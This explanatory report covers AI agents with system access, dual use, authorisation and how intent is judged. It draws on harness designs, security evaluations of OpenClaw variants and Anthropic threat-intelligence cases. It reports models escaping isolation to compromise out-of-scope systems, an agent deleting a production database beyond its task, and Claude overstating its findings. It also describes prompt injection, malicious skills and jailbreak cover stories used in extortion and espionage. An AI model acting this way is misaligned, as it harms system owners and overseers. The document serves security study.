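# Dual-use AI agents with system access and how intent is assessed

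## AI agents, dual use and whose intent is in question

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools. A language model on its own only produces text. Once it can run commands, read or change files and use accounts on a computer, it has system access and can do much of what a person at the keyboard could. Programmers and system administrators use such agents to write code, repair servers and search logs. Intruders use them too, often for the same steps, such as reading a log, opening a settings file or connecting to a second machine. Testing an agent's abilities therefore doesn't establish what people will use it for, and even a record of its actions may not show their purpose. AI developers, security companies, courts and regulators still have to judge purpose, and they do so in different ways.

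Official definitions broadly agree on what an agent consists of. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also includes outside data, memory and planning. Scaffolding, also called the harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions.

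### One task through the loop

Suppose an administrator types "find out why the backup failed". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the cycle that follows in Codex, the coding agent of the ChatGPT maker OpenAI. Applied to the backup, it might run like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the administrator's request, a list of the available tools, and a note on which folders the agent may write to and which actions need approval.
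2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it returns a tool call, to read last night's log.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the result to the prompt. According to the log, the storage server rejected the backup program's login.
4. The model processes the longer prompt and returns another tool call, this time to open the program's settings file. The file names the account and the date on which its password expires.
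5. The model returns a message in place of a tool call, and the loop ends. The password expired on Friday, and every backup since then has failed.

Nobody wrote those steps beforehand, and each one depended on the result of the last. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. Tool calls can also change the machine, so the closing message may be the smallest part of the output. If the administrator had typed "fix the backup", the agent might have gone on to set a new password and restart the job.

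The harness determines what an agent can do. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four necessary conditions: a loop that runs during the task, tools for perceiving and changing the environment, management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. A file permission that blocks access to the payroll folder meets the last condition, but a prompt telling the model to leave the folder alone does not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

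Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, further divide the controls into a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach, and permission rules, which determine which of the reachable actions go ahead without a person's approval. Either can fail while the other holds, so an agent confined to one folder can still wipe that folder. An agent's ability also depends on its harness. In one comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, a package of harness changes increased the number of programming tasks the same model fully solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

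### Permission, purpose and the words for them

The storage password in the example is a credential, which is a password, key or token used to prove identity to a system. NIST's *credential* entry describes a data structure that binds an identity to something its holder controls. Accepting the password establishes which account is calling the server, but not who is using the account or why.

Authorisation is permission from someone entitled to give it, for particular actions on particular systems. A head of IT who tells a contractor to repair the backup has authorised the repair. NIST's *authorization* entry also lists a more technical sense, the access privileges that a system grants to a user or program. Someone can easily have these privileges without permission to use them. The contractor's account may be able to open the payroll files even though nobody gave permission to read them,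 and a thief with a stolen password has all of the account's privileges without any permission.

The scope of an authorisation is the set of systems and actions it covers, which might include a backup server but not a payroll server. Scope matters most in a penetration test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. For example, a bank might hire a firm to break into the bank's website. The parties agree on the limits before the test begins. According to NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry, the agreed rules let the testers "conduct defined activities without the need for additional permissions".

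Something is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a script that runs whenever a user logs in to Windows can start a company's software or restart an intruder's. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example. The script matches an entry in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques from the non-profit MITRE, yet the security experts who assessed the request for the study rated it "quite common" among legitimate users. Many techniques in the catalogue have legitimate uses, so a match does not establish malice.

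Malware is software made or deployed to act against the interests of a computer's owner or user, without valid consent. A remote-control program is a support tool when a help desk installs it with the employee's agreement, but malware when a jealous partner hides it on someone's laptop. Most of the definitions that NIST collects also depend on purpose or permission, with phrases such as "intended to perform an unauthorized process", although a few define malware by type (a virus, a worm). If a program has legitimate uses, inspecting its code is therefore not enough to determine whether it is malware.

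### Developer, user, third party

The intentions of three parties may affect what an agent does: the developer who made it, the user who directs it, and a third party who hijacks it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, makes a similar distinction in its coding rules. Coders first decide whether the harm arose from the use the provider intended or from misuse. For misuse, they record whether the user, a third party, or the deployer (the organisation that put the system to work) was responsible. An incident can count as misuse even if the system ran exactly as designed, provided someone turned it to harm. Harm caused by the system's own errors while it does the work it is evidently for is not classed as misuse.

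Developers can have bad intent themselves, and NIST's notice lists models with deliberately planted backdoors among the risks of agents. More often, developers intend their tools for ordinary work, but that is weak evidence about any particular use. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Its example is a hacker who gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure.

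The third party doesn't need an account. Suppose an outsider uses prompt injection, placing a line in the backup log that is worded as an instruction to send the settings file to an outside address. The harness feeds the log to the model at step three, and the model may follow the planted line as if the administrator had typed it. Gertler and colleagues describe a similar reported vulnerability in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, where a connection to a database service let text from outside users take effect with the agent's authority. An investigator looking at such a run would find a valid credential, an employee's account and an innocent initial request, because the only person with bad intent never logged in.

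Sometimes an AI agent causes harm that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues call these cases mistakes. They imagine an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.

### What intent could mean for a model

Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, and the AI system itself can be that actor. They define misalignment as harm that the system *knowingly* causes against its developer's intent. They acknowledge in a footnote that their notion of knowing is very expansive. It covers harm from a learned "instinctive" bias, and even harm from a model that has learned in training to "honestly believe" that the harmful action is good. Most people would consider a person in that last position mistaken rather than malicious, so "knowingly" does not have its everyday meaning here.

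Intention is hard to assess even when no machine is involved. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that nobody observes an intention directly, and that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. So someone who already knows that harm followed can usually find an intention to fit it.

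From here on, therefore, "intent" refers only to what people intend. For models, the terms are "behaviour", meaning what the model did, and "propensity", meaning how often it behaves in a given way under given conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Researchers can measure both without first deciding whether anything inside a model counts as an intention.

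However, capability and propensity are measured differently. In a standard capability test, more ability means a better chance of success, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. The method that Romero and colleagues build on gives each test item a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3. A system should succeed when its propensity lies between them, provided that nothing else about the item causes it to fail. For example, an agent with too little caution deletes files without checking, and one with too much never finishes the repair.

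*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) examined four propensities, including risk aversion, and found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently in ways their propensities predicted. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested models under pressure in agent settings and found general capability "largely decoupled" from the propensity for unsafe behaviour, so more capable models were not necessarily safer.

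Propensity also varies with the harness. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. OpenAI then built a new evaluation. Gertler and colleagues report that, on this evaluation, the measured propensity to compromise out-of-scope systems could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. This preliminary figure comes from one developer and one evaluation, so it can't be assumed to hold in other settings. It does suggest that a propensity score means little unless evaluators also report the harness they used.

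### Four questions that people run together

Arguments over whether an agent is dangerous, or whether somebody abused it, often mix up four questions:

- What can the tool do?
- What will it agree to do?
- What was it used for?
- Was that use authorised?

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to test its online booking server, and a tester at the firm gives the job to an agent. The agent gets into the server and from there reaches a machine belonging to the hospital's software supplier, which never agreed to a test. Meanwhile, a criminal posing as a tester gives the same kind of agent the same job.

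| | Tester, booking server | Tester, supplier's machine | Criminal, booking server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent break in? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it agree to? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the false story works |
| What is the break-in for? | Finding weaknesses to repair | Finding weaknesses to repair | Theft |
| Is it authorised? | Yes | No | No |

The first row is the same all the way across, which is why capability cannot separate the tester from the criminal. The supplier's machine is the awkward case, because the purpose is good and the permission is missing. The reverse happens too. A business owner who has an agent wipe the firm's own records before a fraud inquiry may have authority over every machine involved, and a thoroughly bad purpose. (What the law makes of either case depends on its own definitions of intent.)

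A model's agreement to a request is also a poor guide to the user's purpose. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their preamble. Both asked the model to copy files that appeared to hold passwords out of a company's cloud storage, then clear the activity logs. All three models refused one version and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues conclude that a user's true intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone.

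Authorisation is also more complicated for agents because permission to pursue a goal does not cover every way of reaching it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes an agent that is authorised to clear up a storage overflow and frees the space by deleting a production database. The paper classes the same command differently depending on the agent's objective. If the agent was still trying to clear the overflow, the deletion is capability misuse, an unauthorised action in pursuit of an authorised objective. If the agent had abandoned that task and taken up destruction as its objective, the deletion is task drift.

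### Older tools and what agents add

Administrators faced the dual-use problem long before language models. In 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses, and critics complained that it would help intruders as readily as network owners. Three years later the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a program for controlling Windows computers remotely. The group presented it as an administration tool, but antivirus companies treated it as malicious. Penetration testers use attack tools professionally. One definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes testers launching real attacks on real systems with "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers".

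Those programs had a limited set of functions, and a person usually decided when to use each one. Agents are more general and act with less direction. They can work towards outcomes "even when objectives are loosely defined" (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), adjusting to results and sometimes creating further agents for parts of the job. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, notes that an ordinary app waits for its user, while OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers, selects and chains its tools without step-by-step direction. Linder and colleagues suggest that policies on what models may do could separate helping a user with guidance or code from executing the actions, and that some organisations may want to allow only the first.

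When an agent acts independently, recovered commands are also weaker evidence of the user's intent. Commands typed into a remote-control program were more or less a record of the operator's choices, but the model generates most of the commands in an agent's session. The user may have written one sentence, and some of the commands may trace back to whoever wrote a file that the agent happened to read.

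## How the same system access can help or harm

When an agent opens a file or restarts a program, the computer performs the same operation no matter who asked for it. The operation helps or harms depending on whether the owner agreed, which system the agent acted on, where the data went, and whether anyone tried to hide the operation. The four main powers that system access gives an agent are running commands, reading files, holding credentials, and persisting after a session ends. OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers, has all four.

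### OpenClaw's design

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw in November 2025, under another name. It is a harness that its owner connects to a language model such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes its central component, the gateway, as a background process on the owner's machine or a rented server. The gateway receives messages from chat apps, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack, and passes them to the model. For example, an owner on a train can text "find the March invoice and send it to the accountant", and OpenClaw can do this on their computer at home.

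Owners can add skills to OpenClaw, which are files of instructions and code for particular tasks. Many come from ClawHub, a public marketplace. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists uses including drafting emails, answering customers and debugging code. IMDA adds that OpenClaw began as a hobby project with limited security controls.

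The agent's memory consists of plain text files. OpenClaw's *Memory* page describes a daily log and an optional file of long-term notes. At the start of a session, the agent reads the logs for that day and the day before. The model retains only what the harness has written to disk, so an owner can check its memory by opening the files.

### Running commands

The operating system runs an agent's commands with the permissions of the harness's user account. OpenClaw's standard set-up is meant for one trusted owner and runs commands without asking for approval. Its security documentation describes this default as a deliberate user-experience choice ("intentional UX").

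A programmer might have the agent test new code, install a missing component and restart a web server. Someone else might use the same access to install spying software or delete a rival's files. Installing software and deleting files are everyday tasks, so what matters most is whose computer it is and whether the owner agreed. Even an owner who agreed to a task may not have agreed to its result. F5, a network security company, warns that an agent asked by its owner to clear out temporary files might wipe an entire drive.

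### Reading files

As in the backup example, the contents of any file the agent opens become part of the prompt. According to IMDA, OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the account that installed it. Unless the owner turns on a sandbox, it can open any file the user can, including those that store its own access tokens.

Access to a user's files lets an agent find one contract among ten years of documents, but it also lets a thief search the same folders for bank details. The two searches look much the same, so the destination of the data is usually better evidence of intent. However, ordinary use also sends data off the machine. OpenClaw typically relies on an outside company's model, so the contents of files and emails may go to that company, and IMDA warns that users may not be aware of this. An investigator who finds that a contract left the computer still has to establish who received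 it and whether the owner had agreed to that.

### Holding credentials

An agent needs a credential to send an email or post on Slack. OpenClaw stores these credentials in files or settings on the computer, and the harness presents them when the agent calls a service.

An agent with access to its owner's calendar can move meetings. Anyone who gains control of the agent can also use the owner's accounts, perhaps to read private mail or write to colleagues in the owner's name. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warns that this activity "often resembles legitimate automation", because the attacker uses valid credentials and the services' standard interfaces. To tell an attack from legitimate automation, an investigator has to know who issued the credential and for what purpose.

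ABCbyD's *Claws for Concern*, an article in a security newsletter, compares two installations of the same kind of agent. The first is on a developer's laptop and has a limited token for a test service, which might be completely fine. The second is on a finance worker's computer, where somebody has given it a token with broad access, and it starts calling services the worker has never used. Neither machine has malware, and there may be no bad intent, but the finance worker's employer never agreed to that access.

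### Persistence

Persistence means continuing to run, or keeping access, after a session, restart or password change. OpenClaw's gateway runs in the background, waiting for messages. The agent can also create scheduled jobs that keep running after the chat ends, and its memory files bring old instructions into new sessions.

An owner might use a scheduled job to get a news summary each morning, and an intruder might use one to keep access to the system. Microsoft notes that attackers who take over an agent often keep their access by changing settings, such as adding a scheduled task or giving a tool permanent approval, and may have little need to install malware. Attackers can also use the agent's memory for this purpose. IMDA describes attacks in which someone plants several notes at different times, each harmless by itself, that together lead the agent to send data out.

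Concealment is probably the most useful sign of harmful intent here. The owner knows about the morning summary and can cancel it, whereas an intruder's job lasts only as long as nobody notices it. But missing records are weaker evidence of concealment than they might seem. IMDA notes that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so an honest owner's records can disappear too.

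### The comparison with remote-access trojans

A remote-access trojan is a malicious program that gets onto a computer by deception and lets an outsider control the computer remotely. F5 argues that OpenClaw "functions as a high-privilege Remote Access Trojan (RAT)" that is controlled in ordinary language. Like such a trojan, OpenClaw runs in the background, accepts instructions over a network, runs commands and opens files. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, it needs access to passwords, browser history and all the files on the system to work as designed, and a WhatsApp message can trigger it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority made a similar comparison, to a "Trojan horse" prone to abuse, as reported in MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026).

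Defenders of OpenClaw can reply that a trojan deceives the computer's owner, while OpenClaw's owner installs it openly and gives it orders. longform.social quotes its creator's pitch: "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." The project's documentation lists the agent's powers, including running arbitrary commands, and warns that no set-up is perfectly secure. By default, the agent ignores private messages from senders the owner hasn't approved. An ordinary installation of OpenClaw isn't malware, because the owner has consented to it.

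The reply is right about ordinary installations. The trojan comparison better describes what an attacker gains by taking control of one, since the remote control is already in place. Consent also covers only the person who gave it, so an employee who installs OpenClaw on a work laptop may not have the employer's consent. In February 2026, a tampered release of the coding agent Cline installed OpenClaw on developers' computers without their consent.

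Even an owner who knowingly installed OpenClaw may not have agreed to everything it runs. IMDA cites a security company's count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub by mid-February 2026. MITRE (2026), reviewing a researcher's demonstration of a poisoned skill, observed that the skill did not need to break the system because it could instruct the system to compromise itself. People other than the owner may also be able to direct the agent. If a team shares an agent on Slack, any permitted sender can direct it to use all of its permissions. OpenClaw's later documentation supports shared use only when team members trust each other.

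### The powers in combination

Each capability is less dangerous alone. An agent that can read files but can't communicate can't leak them, and a stolen password is useless to a program that can't connect to anything. An agent with several capabilities can use one to get past the limits of another. For example, it might find a password in a file, use it to open a database, run a command to copy the records, and schedule a job to repeat the copying every night.

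F5 cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an outsider can use prompt injection to steal the data. Goldman adds that a small mistake in permissions can quickly become serious when OpenClaw chains its skills together.

An administrator might have an agent move a company's customer database to a new server. An intruder who has stolen the administrator's password could have another agent take the same steps.

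| Action on the company's server | Administrator's agent | Intruder's agent | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the running programs and connected machines | To see what the move will affect | To find something worth stealing | The company's consent |
| Open a settings file that holds the database password | To get access for the move | To get access for the theft | Permission to use that password |
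| Copy the customer records | To move them | To sell them | Whether the job covers those records |
| Send the copy to another machine | The company's new server | A server that the intruder rents | Destination |
| Repeat the copy every night | To keep the new server up to date | To collect new customers' details | Whether the company knows about the job |

The server's log could be identical in both cases for the first three steps. At the fourth, it would show a different address, but only someone who knows which machines the company uses could interpret the difference. The best evidence might be outside the server, in a change request that a manager approved the week before.

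Even these facts can mislead. An honest administrator might send the copy to a personal cloud account for convenience, which would look like theft, and a dishonest one might sell the records despite having an approved request. If the company stopped either agent after the second step, it would have no destination to examine, so it would have to rely on what it knew about who was using the account and why.

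### Tests of OpenClaw and its variants

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (April 2026) tested how readily OpenClaw and five related products from Chinese companies carry out steps like these. They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories, modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The categories range from reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) to stealing data and disrupting a business. The overall share of cases in which the attack succeeded ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for QClaw.

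That ranking doesn't show whether the model or the harness was responsible, because the products differed in both. However, Wang and colleagues also ran OpenClaw with both GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and these two setups differ only in the model. KimiClaw also uses Kimi K2.5, so it differs from the second setup only in the harness.

| Successful attacks | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 |
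|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 10 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Obtaining credentials | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Moving to other machines | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Sending stolen data out | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All 13 categories | 40 of 205 | 50 of 205 | 84 of 205 |

Changing the model affected some categories, such as obtaining credentials, but the overall gap between 40 and 50 is small enough to be due to chance. Changing the harness had a larger effect, from 50 to 84, especially in moving to other machines. Wang and colleagues attribute this to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and more permissive controls, but they inferred this from the results without changing those features one at a time. KimiClaw was also better than OpenClaw with the same model at withholding stolen data, so neither harness was safer in every category. A safety score for the model alone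 would not have shown these differences.

In the study, 10 of the researchers' 14 reconnaissance cases succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini, which is the 71.4% reported alongside the count in the table. This rate doesn't measure the chance that a real intrusion would succeed or what OpenClaw's users intend. It is also imprecise because there were only 14 cases, giving a standard 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 88%.

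Counting these cases as attacks is also difficult because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, many reconnaissance steps are dual-use. A technician diagnosing a failed internet connection might begin by checking the computer's network settings, and so might an intruder. The researchers class the step as an attack because they assigned it that purpose. An agent that refused every such request would get the best possible score, 0%, but would be of little help to the technician.

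A larger study followed in June. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, ran 406 tasks on three harnesses with five models each. They tested whether hostile material, such as a malicious skill or a document with hidden instructions, could make an agent leak secrets. To find out, they planted fake credentials with unique markers and checked whether the markers turned up anywhere they shouldn't, such as in outgoing messages. Attacks succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, depending on the combination. (The 70% is unrelated to the 71.4% in the April study, which measured something else.)

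Niu and colleagues also found that the benefit of a safer harness depends on the model. With GPT-5.4, moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw, a variant with extra defences, cut the attack success rate from 70% to 22%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was near 22% on all three harnesses. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw made some kinds of attack more successful. *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) likewise found that harnesses designed for security can remain highly vulnerable to specific risks.

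### Limits that don't depend on intent

A company that can't tell what an agent will be used for can still limit what the agent is able to do. The main ways are least privilege, sandboxing and approval of actions, and each makes the agent less useful.

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its job requires. In the database example, the company could issue a credential that only permits reading the customer records and expires when the move is finished, and could block connections to any machine except the new server. An intruder who took over the agent would face the same restrictions. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything. It also suggests keeping real passwords away from the agent. The agent sends a request containing a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with a short-lived credential.

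Narrow permissions cause extra work and failed tasks when they exclude something the job needs, and people under pressure tend to widen them. In ABCbyD's example of the finance computer, somebody added the broad token because "it kept failing without it".

Sandboxing confines the agent's commands to an isolated environment. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes a version from the internet company Cloudflare, in which OpenClaw runs inside a small virtual machine that shuts down permanently when the task ends. Microsoft advises running OpenClaw only on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts created for the purpose and no sensitive data. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* takes a similar view, and puts "safe" in quotation marks even when describing a disposable sandbox.

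However, an assistant can't answer its owner's email without access to it, and answering email may be why many people wanted OpenClaw. If the owner gives a sandboxed agent an email token, the sandbox still protects the computer's files but doesn't stop the agent from sending a damaging message. OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off unless the owner turns it on, and version 2.0, released in August 2026, kept that default. The June study also gives some evidence that making an agent safer can mean losing functions. Niu and colleagues attribute part of SeClaw's improvement to the removal of features, including the one that loads plugins bundled with skills.

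An approval requirement makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it takes certain actions. IMDA recommends this for payments, deletion of critical data and messages sent on an organisation's behalf. For instance, if a user asks the agent to clean up a folder, it should list the files it plans to delete and wait for an answer. IMDA prefers a pause built into the system to an instruction in the prompt, which a model may bypass or "forget".

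An agent that needs approval overnight may do nothing until its owner wakes up. A person who receives dozens of requests a day may also start approving them without reading them. Most importantly, approval can catch an agent's mistake or a stranger's planted instruction, but it can't stop a thief who is using the agent, because the thief gives the approval. A company worried about its own staff would need a second person to approve the riskiest actions.

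These controls also depend on who runs the harness. An intruder who runs an agent on a separate computer can switch off its sandbox and approval requests. The company then has to rely on the limits it set on its own server, such as which records the stolen account can open and which outside machines the server can contact.

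## What documented attacks reveal about purpose

Attackers have used ordinary coding agents in real intrusions since at least 2025. Some of the most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, whose investigators can see both what a user asked Claude to do and what Claude did. They give each attacker or group a label beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". In most of these cases, the break-in itself could have passed for a penetration test. The clearest evidence of bad intent came from things like a ransom note, the list of victims, or what happened to the stolen data.

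### Extortion under a testing contract

The main case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) is GTG-2002, a criminal who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions for the agent, with a cover story about testing network security under official support contracts, preferred methods, and priorities for choosing targets. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, got into networks, collected credentials and copied out confidential records. It also helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand. The criminal set the goal and the general method but left much of the strategy to the agent.

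A hired tester might also scan a network and collect passwords, so those steps fitted the cover story, but the ransom notes did not. They demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. A tester would also have no use for the "profit plans" Claude Code drew up, which compared blackmailing an organisation with selling its data or extorting the people named in the data. Anthropic illustrates the case with a simulated session summary that lists a "security assessment" as the main focus and extortion as the ultimate goal, so a false purpose and a real one can appear close together in the same record.

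An extortionist writes the ransom note after stealing the data, so the note reveals the purpose too late to prevent the theft. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, which might catch a similar campaign sooner.

### Espionage in small steps

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, but doesn't give the evidence for this. The investigators confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

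The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Their harness divided each intrusion into small technical tasks for separate copies of the agent, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators relied mostly on open-source penetration-testing programs, so neither the individual requests nor the software distinguished them from real testers.

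Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The humans chose the targets and decided when to move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen credentials to get further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Those minutes are probably better evidence of purpose than the hours of automated work, because that is when a person reviewed the results and approved the attack.

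Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was sustained, and spent the next ten days working out its extent. Taken together, the actions looked much less like a test. The agent sorted stolen data by intelligence value and created an extra account to keep its access to a database. Testers sometimes do similar things to show a client what an attacker could achieve, but they report the result to them. These operators seem to have passed their access to other teams for long-term use.

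The agent's own records also needed checking, because Claude often overstated its findings. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. An investigator who relied on its notes without verifying them might blame the attackers for thefts that never happened.

### Inferring a purpose from the victims

Spies don't demand ransoms, so investigators have to judge their purpose more by their targets and what they steal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes the case of GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. The company considers its attribution consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

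The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents set up deceptive websites, sent phishing emails, watched for victims who fell for them, and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. The human operators made each targeting decision and otherwise mostly refined the agents' instruction files.

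The group's choice of victims suggested its purpose. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the development software for a drone's vision system, and targeted the private messages of former senior Ukrainian officials. It also tried to stay hidden, for example by suppressing read receipts that might have alerted people whose WhatsApp conversations it was copying.

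Not every victim fitted the pattern. The group also broke into a North African government technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. An investigator who saw only that intrusion could easily have mistaken it for ordinary criminal data theft, because the link to the war in Ukraine is visible only across many victims.

### Students and bug hunters

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a team of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha. Like security researchers, they looked for unknown flaws in products, wrote code to prove that the flaws were real, and tested the code on their own copies. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive cyber operations.

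The team's agents examined security products and network equipment around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a single month. The lab work alone might have made a promising student portfolio, but the team also tried to exploit the same types of equipment at government organisations in several countries. It targeted about fifty organisations, took bulk student data from an education-technology company, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The humans built the workflows, read their output, and became more involved once they had a way into a network.

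Anthropic calls this an espionage operation. A separate set of thirteen agents collected public material, including US military documents, on subjects that matched state intelligence priorities. But the operators' hands-on intrusions all targeted victims inside China, which is odd for people spying on China's behalf, and Anthropic doesn't name a sponsor. The evidence that they broke into systems is much stronger than the evidence of who they did it for. Their studies and job applications don't settle the question, since honest researchers and government hackers might have the same background.

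ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. Anthropic disrupted several clusters of people it suspects are affiliates, which it tracks as GTG-50014. One of them searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider, extracted the data of about 200 of its customers, and then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. The humans typically set a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. They kept control of the money, through extortion demands and a shop for stolen payment cards.

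One of these intruders also claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the intruder had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, each company had a genuine record of paying this person for useful help, and anyone reviewing the intruder's account might reasonably have treated those payments as a sign of good faith.

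A bounty programme authorises people to look for certain flaws and report them, not to steal customer data. The bounty payments may therefore be evidence of legitimate work but irrelevant to the thefts. The intruder apparently also collected other people's flaw reports from the bounty system for reconnaissance.

### Attacks on somebody else's account

All of this assumes the provider knows whose activity it is seeing. Programs usually call a model with an API key that bills usage to a particular customer, and someone who steals the key can use the model in that customer's name.

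GTG-50029 was a French-speaking hacker who acted alone and for a political cause. In spring 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and the software companies that served them. Anthropic found that the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacker had built a tool that found keys in publicly available software packages and switched between them, so the malicious requests mixed with those of the keys' owners.

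Suppose a web-design firm accidentally publishes its key. The provider has a year of ordinary requests from the firm, mostly to fix website code. When the hacktivist starts using the key, the provider receives requests about website code from both the firm and the hacktivist, all under the firm's name. The hacktivist's requests look less suspicious because of the firm's good record. If the provider spots the attack, the firm is the obvious suspect, and banning its account cuts off a customer whose only mistake was exposing its key.

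Anthropic says attackers can sell a stolen key, run their work at someone else's expense, and have that work attributed to the key's owner. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, which would have made the first victim look like the source of the later attacks. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, also switched to a victim's keys. Demand for stolen access is growing. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Google found that underground prices for it had more than doubled in 2026.

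The hacktivist's targets and use of the data eventually made the purpose fairly clear. The hacktivist used agents to carry out reconnaissance, review code and vet findings, and breached at least 14 of 42 tracked targets. About 140,000 records taken from one campaign-management platform included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then combined stolen data with older leaks and published a service where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement. The hacktivist may have had no financial motive, so a provider that looked only for ransom demands could have missed the attack.

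### The wider count

These cases are a small part of the published record. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public tracker of attacks in which someone used AI or is credibly suspected of using it. The tracker lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026.

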